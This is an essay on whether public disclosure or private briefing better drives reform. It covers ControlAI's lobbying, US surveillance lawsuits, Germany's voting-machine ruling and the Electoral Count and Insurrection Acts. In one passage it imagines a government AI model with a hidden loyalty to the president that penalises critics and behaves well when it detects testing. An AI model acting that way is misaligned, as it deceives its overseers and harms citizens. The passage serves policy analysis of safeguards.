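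Fear of terrorism is another possible explanation. Legislators expected more blame for an attack than for excessive surveillance, so they might have voted the same way after a fully public debate. Congress had passed the original Patriot Act in public within weeks of the 2001 attacks. The executive also didn't get everything it wanted. The Protect America Act was due to expire after six months, and in February 2008 the House let it lapse despite the president's warnings. Congress restored most of the power that July, in a longer law with more court supervision. The end of the email programme is another exception, if Wyden and Udall caused it.

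Private briefing will probably work better for some safeguards than for others. If the Defense Department wanted stronger protection against tampering with its drones, a closed briefing might be enough to persuade Congress to pay for it. A limit on the president's command of those drones would be much harder to pass this way, because the administration would write the briefing papers and decide who could discuss them.

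### Telling lawmakers about AI

The campaign group ControlAI briefs lawmakers in private, but it has no classified information to protect, so they can check what they hear and repeat it to anyone. The briefings cover the risk that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. The group's campaign for binding regulation is not specifically about power grabs.

Alfour (2026), who originated the campaign, explains the thinking behind it in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the danger of extinction. He divides political work into attention, information, persuasion and action. He thinks other groups worry too much about persuasion and avoid the subject because it sounds extreme. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step because lawmakers do not want to die either.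 Getting their attention is harder, and ControlAI does it mostly by sending them unsolicited emails.

Alfour reports that the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign. If all 112 had attended a briefing, up to three-quarters of those briefed agreed. That proportion is impressive, but lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are likely to be more interested in it than those who don't. The supporters endorsed a statement that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

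Alfour credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and the other on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. *Best practices already exist* describes a similar effort in Canada, where one ControlAI employee persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to take a public position and prompted activity in parliament.

A commenter on Alfour's post was unimpressed and counted only 35 of the 112 supporters in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The others were in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence, while the rest had said nothing or had talked about matters such as deepfakes and data centres. In February 2026, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so 35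 signatures on a statement critical of AI may not be hard to get.

Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to be convinced of the whole argument to pass a law that stops companies making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that he wants to build a sequence of public political acts, each more difficult and important than the last, and his post says that the group is now moving on to action. He also insisted that his point was narrower. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, but 112 politicians had heard about it and signed.

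He is right about that, and a small search of five MPs cannot show that the others did nothing. But the signatures are better evidence of lawmakers' willingness to listen than of how hard they will work afterwards. Wyden listened, understood and worked hard for years, but could not change the law until his colleagues and the public knew what he knew.

ControlAI's campaign also doesn't test private briefing alone, because the group advertises to the public and asks lawmakers for their public support. Supporters can show colleagues who else has signed, which readers of the Section 215 paper could not do. This openness may partly explain the campaign's support, and Alfour's figures cannot separate its effect from that of the meetings.

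Persuading lawmakers would probably be harder in a campaign about power grabs than it was for Alfour, because of the finger-pointing that Davidson fears. Anyone briefing lawmakers on how a head of government could misuse military AI would have to tell some of them that the danger might come from their own party's leader.

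## What courts need on the public record

A legislator who suspects that a law is dangerous can call a hearing or draft a bill, but a judge has to wait until someone sues. In a US federal court, that person must first show that she has standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. She must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, trace it to whatever she is challenging, and show that a ruling in her favour could remedy it.

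The rest of the case depends on disclosed facts too. Each side must see the other's evidence to challenge it. Judges normally publish their reasons so that a higher court can correct mistakes and everyone else can tell what the law requires. A claimant can lose at any of these stages because of secrecy.

### Two lawsuits against the same official

James Clapper, the intelligence director who gave Wyden a false answer in 2013, was the defendant in two well-known cases about secret surveillance. The first concerned Section 702, part of the 2008 law that replaced the lapsed Protect America Act. Section 702 let the government intercept foreigners' calls and emails without naming each target to the secret surveillance court, which instead approved general procedures.

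Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers sued on the day the law took effect. They regularly spoke to the kind of people the government was likely to monitor. One of them, Scott McKay, was a lawyer whose client had been acquitted of terrorism charges. He said the government had already intercepted 10,000 of that client's calls and 20,000 of his emails under an older law. An appeals court let the case proceed because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept the plaintiffs' conversations.

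In the US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five justices to four threw the case out. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending". He listed five things that would all have to happen before Section 702 harmed the plaintiffs:

1. The government would have to target the foreigners they spoke to.
2. It would have to use Section 702 rather than one of its other powers.
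3. The secret court would have to approve its procedures.
4. The interception would have to succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would have to be among those intercepted.

The plaintiffs could only guess about these things because the government kept its targets secret. They argued that they were already being harmed because they had to take expensive precautions, such as travelling to meet people in person. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. He quoted a lower-court judge's complaint that otherwise anyone could gain standing "for the price of a plane ticket".

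Section 702 was a published law, and the plaintiffs who challenged it understood it very well. They lost because they did not know whom the government was targeting. Understanding gaps in the law, which is mostly what advocates of openness want for the public, was not enough in this case to get a ruling on the merits.

The justices had also discussed whether the government could tell a judge in private if it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito found the idea "puzzling". He wrote that the plaintiffs had to prove their own case, and that a terrorist could use such a procedure to find out whether he was under surveillance, because the judge's decision to dismiss or continue the case would reveal it.

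Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the harm was as likely as most things that common sense tells us will happen, because the government had the means and a strong motive to listen to these conversations and had listened to similar ones before. The majority answered that other people could still challenge Section 702, including a company ordered to help with the surveillance or a defendant prosecuted with the results. It added that even if nobody else could sue, that would not be a reason to let these plaintiffs sue.

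Just over three months later, the Guardian revealed the phone-records programme by publishing a leaked order to part of the telephone company Verizon. The ACLU was a customer, and it sued within a week.

The Supreme Court had reversed the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in the Amnesty case. When the Second Circuit decided *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), it applied the stricter test, and the ACLU passed. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that the plaintiffs "need not speculate", because the government's own orders proved that it had collected their records. The government argued that nobody was injured unless an analyst looked at the records, but the judges held that collecting them was enough.

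The court then ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The government claimed that everybody's calls were "relevant to an authorized investigation" because some future investigation might need them. The judges pointed out that this theory would also let the government collect everyone's medical and financial records. They did not believe Congress would have made such an enormous change in such ordinary words.

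The government also argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Judges often presume that legislators who renew a law know how courts and officials have interpreted it. The Second Circuit refused to presume this because many members of Congress, and the entire public, had not known about the programme. It reasoned that when an interpretation is public, citizens who dislike it can complain to their representatives, so silence may mean that few object. Officials who privately brief a few legislators therefore cannot rely on a court to treat a later vote to renew the law as approval.

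The victory was limited. The judges did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and they declined to stop it at once because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called the practical effect "mostly symbolic". And the ACLU had standing only because a contractor had broken the secrecy rules.

### When the evidence is secret

A claimant with clear standing may still be unable to get the evidence she needs. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, killing several civilian observers. Three of their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and the lower courts ruled for the widows.

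In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US Supreme Court reversed that result six to three and established the state secrets privilege. The government may withhold evidence if there is a "reasonable danger" that producing it would reveal military matters that should stay secret for national security, a test quoted in *State Secrets*, a chapter in a legal reference work. Once the government has shown such a danger, a judge should not insist on examining the evidence, even in private.

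The justices never saw the report. The Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security* summarises a book by the legal scholar Louis Fisher, who argues that the justices could have examined the report privately or let the widows win. Instead the widows settled for a total of $170,000, according to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*.

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996. It contained no secrets but did contain information suggesting negligence, as another ABA Journal article, *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*, explains. Some of the families went back to court, claiming Air Force officials had lied to the justices. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) reported that the government denied any fraud.

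Some military documents are dangerous to publish, but the judges could not know whether this one was dangerous or only embarrassing, because they took the word of the department that the widows were suing. One case doesn't show how often governments use the privilege to hide embarrassing facts.

### Germany's voting computers

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed a button, and the machine stored the vote on an electronic module and counted it that evening. There was no paper ballot to recount. The interior ministry had approved the machines but would not publish the test reports or their supporting documents, because Nedap considered them company secrets.

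EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) identifies the two voters who objected as the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist. Parliament rejected their complaints, so they went to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court about tests done in 2006 on a similar Dutch model. It said that someone with brief training could replace the chip holding the software in under five minutes, and could make the machine move votes from one party to another. The ministry replied that people can rig paper elections too, and that an attacker would first have to get past each local authority's security.

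The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It did not decide who was right about the voting machines' security. The court derived the requirement from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. Voters hand power to parliament through an election, so they need a better reason to trust the result than an official's assurance.

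The court considered possible substitutes and rejected them. A voter can see from a message on the screen that the machine has registered a vote, but not which vote it has stored. Official testing takes place long before election day, and only experts can judge it. Publishing the software's source code would not help much either, because only experts could judge that too. The judges also worried about scale, since a single faulty or corrupted program could affect every machine that ran it, whereas rigging paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

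Their ruling still allowed voting machines, such as one that prints a paper record for the voter to check before casting her vote and for officials to keep for a recount. But the ministry's regulation required no such check, so the court declared both the regulation and the use of the Nedap machines in 2005 unconstitutional. It let the election result stand because nobody had found any sign of a malfunction or tampering. Germany did not use the machines in the next parliamentary election, that September.

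This judgment is the closest parallel in constitutional law to the case for openness, and in one respect it is stricter. Kerckhoffs's principle is about a system's design, whereas the German judges wanted ordinary people to be able to check what the system had done. Publishing a military AI's model spec, as Davidson recommends, would fail that standard unless people could also confirm that the AI follows the spec.

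In other respects the judgment supports the case for openness less directly. It concerns checking results, and does not oblige anyone to publicise weaknesses, such as how to hack a voting machine. Its reasoning also depends on the special place of elections in a democracy. Even for elections, the court allowed exceptions that serve other constitutional interests, such as postal voting, which the public cannot watch but which lets more people take part. A government would surely argue that national defence justifies much wider exceptions for an army.

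The Wiesners also benefited from a procedure that Americans suing over surveillance do not have. One of them objected to the results in 30 constituencies across five states, and the court did not ask whether a machine had miscounted his own vote. He would probably have lost under the Supreme Court's test in the Amnesty case, since he had no evidence that any machine had miscounted. How much a claimant needs to know therefore depends partly on a country's rules about who may sue.

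### What judges can do behind closed doors

Courts examine secret evidence in private and sometimes act on it. On 2 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) issued a secret order about the NSA's phone-records programme. He had learned that the agency was comparing incoming records every day with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of reasonable suspicion. The government had been describing the list inaccurately to the court since 2006.

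Walton wrote that the privacy rules had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. But he let the agency keep collecting them, because officials insisted that the programme was vital to national security. The public could not read the order until September 2013, according to the ACLU.

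In October 2011 the same court ruled on Section 702, the law at issue in the Amnesty case. According to a Georgetown University summary of the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2011), the NSA had misled the court and acquired tens of thousands of messages sent entirely within the United States. Judge John Bates approved most of the programme but held that the rules for part of it violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The government had 30 days to fix the problem, and it changed its rules. Bates's opinion was still classified sixteen months later, when the Supreme Court dismissed the Amnesty case without deciding the plaintiffs' claim that the law was unconstitutional.

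Supporters of private briefing can fairly cite these rulings. Both judges restrained the executive using facts that no outside claimant could have obtained. However, they learned of the problems because the government reported them. Lawfare quotes Bates's complaint that this was the third time in less than three years that officials had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme. The violations Walton dealt with had lasted more than two years, and the NSA's explanation was partly that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. A judge who hears only from the government depends on it both to be honest and to understand its own systems.

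A court can hear evidence in secret and still hear both sides. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Judge Murray Gurfein heard some of the evidence in private, with the newspaper's lawyers in the room, and ruled for the Times. According to Judge Robert Sack's separate opinion in *ACLU v. Clapper*, Gurfein had seemed to favour the government until the newspaper's lawyers pressed the government's first witness to say exactly which passages would endanger the country, and why.

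The newspaper already had the documents, so letting its lawyers in revealed nothing new to them. That is seldom true in surveillance cases. Bates argued in 2014 that an outside privacy advocate would be unnecessary, and perhaps counterproductive, in most of the secret court's work, which concerns the facts about particular targets. He may be right about those cases, but his reasoning doesn't extend to interpreting a law that affects everyone's phone records. The Second Circuit suggested that it had read Section 215 differently from the secret court partly because it had heard both sides.

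### Suing over a secret loyalty

Suppose an engineer publicly claims that the AI model controlling the army's drones has a secret loyalty to the president. A woman who organises protests sues to keep the drones out of service. To show that they threaten her, she would have to argue that the loyalty exists, that the president will give an unlawful order, that the drones will obey it, that no officer or safeguard will stop them, and that they will act against her protest. This chain of assumptions is as long as the one in the Amnesty case, and she would very probably lose, even if many newspapers had explained what a secret loyalty is. If she waited until the harm was certainly impending, the drones might already be on the street and a court order might come too late.

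Someone the model had already harmed would have a better chance. Suppose a civilian agency uses the same model to decide which flooded towns get aid first, and it puts a town last after the mayor criticises the president. If the town sued, its lawyers would need to know several things.

| What the town must show | What its lawyers would need to know | Where they might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| An injury | The town lost aid that it would otherwise have received | The agency's published criteria and its decisions about other towns |
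| A link to the model | The agency used this model, and no official independently reached the same decision | A notice that AI took part in the decision, and records of what it recommended |
| A link to the loyalty | The model would have ranked the town higher if the mayor had praised the president | Tests on an exact copy of the model, or a document from the developer |
| A remedy | The agency could decide again without the model | The contract, or testimony from officials |

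The lawyers might be able to establish unlawful discrimination without proving who planted the loyalty, if repeated tests showed that the model punished the president's critics. But a model might behave well whenever it detected a test, so the lawyers would also want records of real decisions.

The government could still withhold much of this. The developer would probably call the training data a company secret, as Nedap did with its test documents. Because the army used the same model, the government might also claim the state secrets privilege, and a judge who followed *Reynolds* might accept the claim without looking at the evidence.

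A closed hearing would be more useful if the town's lawyers and an independent expert could attend and test the model themselves. Alito's worry about tipping off a terrorist has less force here, because a finding that the model has a secret loyalty would mostly alert the person who planted it. The tests might reveal some military capabilities, which justifies holding them in private but not hearing only from the government. A sworn statement from the agency that the model was loyal to nobody would be weak evidence, because the official who signed it could be honest and still be wrong, especially if earlier AI models had passed the loyalty on without any employee's knowledge.

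The town's lawyers would not need a well-informed public to win. One engineer with the right document might give them enough evidence, as one leaked order did for the ACLU. But claimants should not have to depend on leaks. Congress could require agencies to tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them, to keep records of what it recommended, and to publish audit results. When a statute entitles someone to information, US courts have sometimes accepted that withholding it is itself an injury. With the right statute, the protest organiser might be able to sue over a missing audit report before the army put the drones into service.

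## Whether public knowledge leads to reform: two American statutes

Only Congress could pass such a disclosure law, and Congress can leave a legal weakness unfixed for decades after experts have described it in print. It did so with the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which set the rules for counting electoral votes in presidential elections. President Trump's lawyers tried to exploit the Act's ambiguities after he lost the 2020 election, and Congress rewrote the Act two years later. The Insurrection Act, which lets a president use soldiers inside the United States, has also drawn plenty of criticism, but by early 2026 its critics had succeeded only in undoing an expansion that Congress made in 2006.

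### Who counts the electoral votes?

Americans choose their president through 538 electors, who meet in their states in December and send certificates of their votes to Washington. The Twelfth Amendment requires the president of the Senate, who is normally the vice president, to open the certificates in front of both chambers of Congress, "and the votes shall then be counted". As Lawfare explains, the passive voice leaves open who counts the votes and who decides which are valid.

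The question became urgent after the election of 1876, when four states sent competing sets of electoral votes. Congress appointed a special commission, and the dispute ended only two days before the inauguration. Congress took another ten years to agree on permanent rules.

Under the Electoral Count Act, the vice president opened the certificates state by state in alphabetical order and asked for objections. An objection needed the signatures of one senator and one representative. The chambers then separated to debate it for up to two hours and vote. If a state had sent a single set of votes, Congress had to count it unless both chambers rejected it. If a state had sent several, Congress counted whichever set both chambers accepted. If the chambers disagreed, Congress counted the set certified by the governor.

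The statute itself was much harder to follow. *The Conscientious Congressman's Guide to the Electoral Count Act of 1887* (Siegel, 2004) called it "turgid and repetitious" and noted that one of its sentences ran to 275 words. One section made a state's final decision about its electors binding on Congress, while another seemed to let Congress reject any state's votes. The political scientist John Burgess complained in 1888 that the wording was "almost unintelligible". Siegel, a law professor, found that the Supreme Court, Al Gore and the governor of Florida all misread the Act during the disputed election of 2000.

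Siegel concluded from the original debates that Congress had meant to give the vice president hardly any influence over the result. The congressman who introduced the bill to the House in 1886 had said that it would settle this point. But the vice president could still rule on procedure, and his rulings stood unless both chambers overturned them. A vice president whose party controlled one chamber might therefore have more influence than Congress had intended.

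Some scholars doubted that the Act was valid. Kesavan (2002), in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?*, argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to make such rules and that a Congress of the 1880s could not bind its successors. He admitted that the prevailing view was against him.

### A warning fourteen months before the election

In August 2019, *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election*, by the election law professor Foley (2019), described how the Act might fail at the next election. Late-counted ballots tend to favour Democrats, so an apparent Republican lead in Pennsylvania or Arizona might disappear after election night. If Congress then received two sets of electoral votes from the same state, it would have to rely on rules that were "ambiguous and vulnerable to partisan posturing". In the most frightening scenario, the dispute would remain unresolved at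 the inauguration, and the military would not know who was entitled to the nuclear codes. Foley urged Congress to amend the Act before that could happen.

Foley also set out the argument that a partisan vice president would use. On this reading, somebody must have the final word, and it must be the vice president because the Twelfth Amendment gives nobody else an active part in the proceedings and the two chambers only watch. Foley plainly disliked this argument and described the replies to it, but he acknowledged that politicians had been making it since before 1876.

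The pseudonymous blogger Tree of Woe copied out these passages that winter and, in *Who Counts the Votes of the Presidential Electors?*, concluded that Vice President Mike Pence might be "the most powerful man in America right now". When another blogger objected that Foley had rejected the argument, Tree of Woe answered that Foley would hardly have written a whole article about an argument that was easy to dismiss. This reply is awkward for anyone who publishes warnings, because a careful scholar who takes a loophole seriously makes it look more respectable. Nothing suggests that Trump's lawyers read the blog, but they had found the scholarship themselves.

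### What the lawyers cited

Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer advising the Trump campaign, began with a modest proposal about Wisconsin, where Trump had narrowly lost and wanted a recount. His memo of 18 November, *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes* (Chesebro, 2020), argued that the campaign had until 6 January to win in court, as long as Trump's electors voted on 14 December as if he had won.

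Chesebro's precedent, which he took from a blog post that two legal writers had published that October, was Hawaii in 1960. Hawaii's governor had certified Richard Nixon as the winner by 141 votes, but John Kennedy's electors met and voted anyway. A recount put Kennedy ahead, and a new certificate reached Congress on the morning of the count. Nixon, presiding as vice president, suggested counting Hawaii for Kennedy, and nobody objected. Chesebro also cited Kesavan, as well as a 2001 article by the Harvard professor Laurence Tribe and a 2016 article by Chris Land and David Schultz, *On the Unenforceability of the Electoral Count Act*.

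By 6 December Chesebro had expanded the plan. In *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14*, he proposed that Trump's electors vote in six states that Joe Biden had won. If lawsuits were still pending in all six on 6 January, he wrote, Pence could announce that he alone had the power to count the votes and that the Act was unconstitutional. Chesebro added that he was "not necessarily advising this course of action". He thought the Supreme Court would probably rule against Pence in the end, but that the dispute would gain time and keep attention on Trump's claims of fraud.

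To make the extra votes look routine, Chesebro quoted an essay on CNN's website by Van Jones and Lawrence Lessig, two prominent liberals. They had suggested that both sides' electors should vote in Pennsylvania if the state had not certified a winner, but by 6 December all six states had certified Biden's victory. A week later, according to CBS News' *Email to Giuliani reveals plan to keep Trump in office*, Chesebro sent Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani notes on what he called the "President of the Senate" strategy.

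John Eastman, a constitutional law professor in California, came to the idea indirectly through Foley. In October 2020 Bruce Colbert, who ran a property owners' association, asked him to help with a letter to Trump. The draft proposed asking the Supreme Court to declare that the vice president decides which votes count. The emails in Colbert (2020), *New Recommendations for Letter to President Trump*, show that Colbert based his proposals on problems Foley had raised. Eastman was unimpressed at first. In CNN's *January 6 Committee Hearings Continue* (2022), a transcript of a congressional hearing, a committee member says Eastman responded to the draft by pointing out that the Twelfth Amendment only has the vice president open the ballots.

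On 3 December Eastman told Colbert that he had finished Foley's article, which he called "interesting". In the same email he discussed how to argue in court if their goal was to confirm the vice president's power to choose between competing sets of votes. This sequence does not prove that the article changed his mind. Trump had lost the election in the meantime, which gave Eastman another reason to reconsider. The committee also suspected that he had never believed the theory.

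Before the end of December Eastman had put the idea into a two-page memo, *January 6 scenario*. Pence would declare that seven states had no validly appointed electors. Of the remaining 454 votes, Trump had 232 and Biden 222, so Pence would announce that Trump had won. If Democrats insisted on the usual 270 votes, Pence would send the election to the House of Representatives, where each state would have one vote and Republicans controlled 26 delegations. Eastman later implied in the Claremont Review of Books that this was not the advice he gave. Pence's lawyer noted on 5 January that Eastman was recommending a delay instead, so that state legislatures could choose between the rival electors.

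The two-page memo names only one modern scholar, Tribe. The longer *January 6 scenario* of 3 January also links to a September 2020 article to support its arithmetic, but that article was meant to rule out a different manoeuvre. Its title states that Republicans cannot throw the election into the House so that Trump wins. Chesebro could be just as selective. In his *Filibuster talking points* (2021), he claimed a "strong scholarly consensus" that the Act could not bind the Senate, but named only one article, also by Tribe.

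Eastman used the scholarship to try to persuade Pence's staff. On 5 January he sent Foley's article to the vice president's lawyer, Greg Jacob, in an email with the subject line *Here's the key article discussing the VP's 12th Amendment authority* (2021). Fifteen minutes later he sent Kesavan's article and said there were credible arguments on both sides.

Eastman had been much less keen on a public debate. Someone had suggested that a congressional committee hold hearings on whether the Act was constitutional. In *Draft 2, with edits*, an email of 23 December, Eastman (2020) opposed this because hearings "could invite counter views". He thought it better for Pence "just to act boldly and be challenged". This is strong evidence for openness, since one of the plan's main architects thought that public discussion would weaken it. He could freely use the legal argument, which had been in law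 journals for years, but he did not want legislators examining it publicly two weeks before the count.

### Pence's lawyers had read the same articles

Jacob (2022) told Congress in *Written Statement of Gregory F. Jacob* that by 23 December his small team had studied the records of every electoral count in American history and analysed every law review article on whether the Electoral Count Act was constitutional. He called this preparation "critical" because it meant nobody could surprise them with an argument in the hectic days before the count.

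Jacob (2021), in *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals*, warned Pence the day before Congress met to count the electoral votes that Eastman's plan would violate several provisions of the Electoral Count Act. These included the rules on counting states in alphabetical order, calling for objections and limiting adjournments. Eastman had conceded that the plan violated the Act and that majorities in both chambers would oppose it. Jacob predicted that Pence would probably lose in court. If the courts stayed out, Pence would be alone in a standoff with both chambers, with nobody to resolve it.

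Pence refused to go along with the plan, saying publicly on 6 January 2021 that he had no power to choose which votes to count. Trump urged him to act anyway, and a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the proceedings for about six hours. Congress then rejected objections to the votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania, and Pence announced Biden's victory early the next morning. Jacob did not think the legal research had decided the outcome. Pence's first instinct had been that the framers of the Constitution would never have given one person such power, and he never changed his view.

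Open analysis therefore gave Trump's lawyers citations, a precedent and the outline of a plan, and it prepared Pence's lawyers to answer them. Withholding it would probably not have prevented the attempt. The argument for the vice president's power was older than the Act, and neither of Chesebro's memos cited Foley. Foley's article may have mattered more to Colbert and Eastman, but they were working on the idea alongside Chesebro, who had his own sources.

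### The reform of December 2022

Published work also helped Congress repair the law. By June 2022, *How to Pick a President* (Craig 2022) offered a guide to reform, and Foley's *Reforming the Electoral Count Act* proposed the simple remedy of having courts rather than Congress resolve disputes. President Biden signed the Electoral Count Reform Act on 29 December 2022. Its main changes address problems that scholars had described or that Trump's lawyers had tried to exploit.

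| Issue | Act of 1887 | Act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president's role | Opens certificates and presides, with no explicit ban on resolving disputes | "Solely ministerial", with no power to accept, reject or judge electoral votes |
| Signatures needed for an objection | One senator and one representative | One-fifth of each chamber (20 senators and 87 representatives if every seat is filled) |
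| Grounds for objecting | Unclear | Only that the state did not lawfully certify the electors, or that an elector did not regularly give a vote |
| Competing sets of electors | The chambers choose, with the governor's certificate as a fallback | Congress must accept the certificate of the governor or another official whom state law names, unless a court has corrected it |
| Disputes over certification | No special court procedure | A fast hearing before three federal judges, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court |
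| A state that "failed to make a choice" on election day | The legislature may choose the method of appointing electors later | No such power, though a state may extend voting after a catastrophe under rules it has already passed |

The objections raised in 2021 would have fallen short of the new threshold. The new Act requires 20 senators to raise an objection. About a dozen had planned to object before the attack, and only seven voted to reject Pennsylvania's votes after it.

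It is less clear that the reform would have stopped a determined vice president. Eastman and Chesebro wanted Pence to treat the Act as unconstitutional, and a future vice president could treat the new one the same way. He would now be defying a clear and recent prohibition, so judges and colleagues would be less likely to support him. Lawfare considers the remaining weaknesses narrow but warns that officials might refuse to comply. Jacob also favoured reform, but noted that the old law had already been clear about the vice president's role. He thought new statutes would do little good unless leaders and citizens were loyal to the rule of law.

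### Specialists knew long before the public did

As with the phone-records programme, how long the reform took depends on whose knowledge is taken as the starting point. It came eighteen years after Siegel's article and more than three years after Foley's, but less than two years after most Americans first had any reason to care.

Mickey, a political scientist, and colleagues noted that few observers had heard of the Act before the 2000 election. The dispute over that election made it briefly famous, but Congress responded by funding better voting machines and did not amend the Act. Politicians did learn how easy it was to object. Jacob pointed out that members had objected to Florida's votes in 2001, Ohio's in 2005 and those of eight states in 2017, mostly as political theatre. In all three years, the objections came from Democrats after a Republican had won. Legislators had thus used the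 Act's weakness themselves without fixing it.

The warnings reached the general press before the 2020 election, including in Business Insider's *Congress is remarkably unprepared for a contested presidential election* (2020). But reading that a procedure might go wrong is very different from watching on television as a mob interrupts it. Foley's article has about 8,200 downloads on the website where he first posted it, a large readership for legal scholarship but a tiny one for a country of more than 300 million people. Many of those downloads probably came after the attack.

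Public attention was only part of what changed. Ford (2022) reported in January that conservative commentators had begun to support reform. He quoted a *Wall Street Journal* editorial arguing that reform gave neither party an advantage, and that nobody knew who would control each chamber in 2025. Republicans also had a reason of their own, separate from the editorial's argument. Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the electoral count in January 2025 as vice president, and they would not have wanted her to claim the powers that Eastman had said Pence had. The Senate's Republican leader supported the bill, and Congress passed it as part of a large spending package that both parties wanted to finish before the end of the year.

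### The president's power to use troops at home

Trump's supporters had other laws in mind in December 2020. One of Colbert's emails to Eastman mentions an activist's comments about the "relevant use" of the Insurrection Act. The Act is a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. It is the main exception to an 1878 law that generally forbids the army to enforce civilian law.

A president can invoke the Insurrection Act in three situations. The least controversial is when a state asks for help against an insurrection. He may also send troops without the state's consent if he considers that "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages", or a rebellion, make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Third, he may use troops against any insurrection, domestic violence, "unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that deprives people of constitutional rights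 the state will not protect, or that obstructs federal law.

Critics think these terms are far too broad. Congress did not define "insurrection" or "domestic violence", and two people planning to block an immigration officer's car might count as a conspiracy that obstructs federal law. The president must order the crowd to disperse before he uses troops, but he does not need Congress's approval, and the deployment has no time limit. In an 1827 case about an earlier militia law, the Supreme Court ruled that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists. Courts might still review what the troops do, or a decision made in bad faith, but nobody knows how much they would be willing to review.

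The broad wording has sometimes protected people. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them in. If the Act had required the governor's consent, Eisenhower could not have used it. The last president to invoke it before the disputes of the 2020s was George H. W. Bush in 1992, when California's governor asked for help with riots in Los Angeles. Presidents' caution and officers' reluctance to police their own country have limited the Act's use more than its text has, and automated forces would lack that reluctance.

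### An expansion that lasted fifteen months

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, federal and state officials argued over who should command the troops in Louisiana. Congress responded in October 2006 with a short provision in the annual defence bill. It let the president use troops to restore order after a natural disaster, an epidemic, a terrorist attack or any "other condition" if he decided that a state could not cope with the violence.

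Governors of both parties objected. They normally command the National Guard in their own states, and the new wording made it easier for a president to take it from them during an emergency. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, complained that Congress had made the change with hardly any debate. He and the Republican Kit Bond proposed a repeal, and Congress put it in the next defence bill. President George W. Bush vetoed that bill over an unrelated dispute about Iraq, then signed a revised version in January 2008 with the repeal still in it.

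No disaster had exposed the flaw, and most Americans had probably never heard of it, although a *New York Times* editorial had criticised the provision. The governors did not need a mass campaign because they already understood the problem, stood to lose power and could press their own states' senators. Informing a few dozen well-placed people was enough, and supporters of private briefing might cite the case for that reason. But the governors argued publicly and, unlike the senators who knew about the phone-records programme, were free to tell anyone what they wanted and why.

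### Reform proposals and new deployments

The older and broader parts of the Act survived. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump threatened to send the military into states whose governors did not stop the unrest. His defence secretary publicly opposed invoking the Act, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to restrict it. In 2022 the House committee investigating the Capitol attack reported that people around Trump had discussed using the Act, but only asked other committees to examine the risk further.

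In 2024 a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute published a more detailed plan. Its leaders were Bob Bauer, White House counsel under Barack Obama, and Jack Goldsmith, a senior Justice Department official under George W. Bush. The group proposed removing the law's vaguest terms, requiring the president to consult governors and report promptly to Congress, and ending a deployment after 30 days unless Congress extended it.

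In June 2025, five months after returning to office, Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids, despite the governor's objection. He later sent Guard troops to Washington and Memphis and tried to deploy them in Portland and Chicago. For the Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago deployments, he didn't rely on the Insurrection Act. He used a statute that lets a president take control of the Guard when he cannot enforce the law with "the regular forces". In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued. It thought "regular forces" probably meant the professional military, so the president could use the statute only where he had legal authority to enforce the law with those forces. The Insurrection Act is the most obvious source of that authority, so the ruling made invoking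 it more attractive.

In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the Act in Minneapolis, where people were protesting after an immigration officer killed a woman. The Pentagon told about 1,500 soldiers in Alaska to prepare for a possible deployment.

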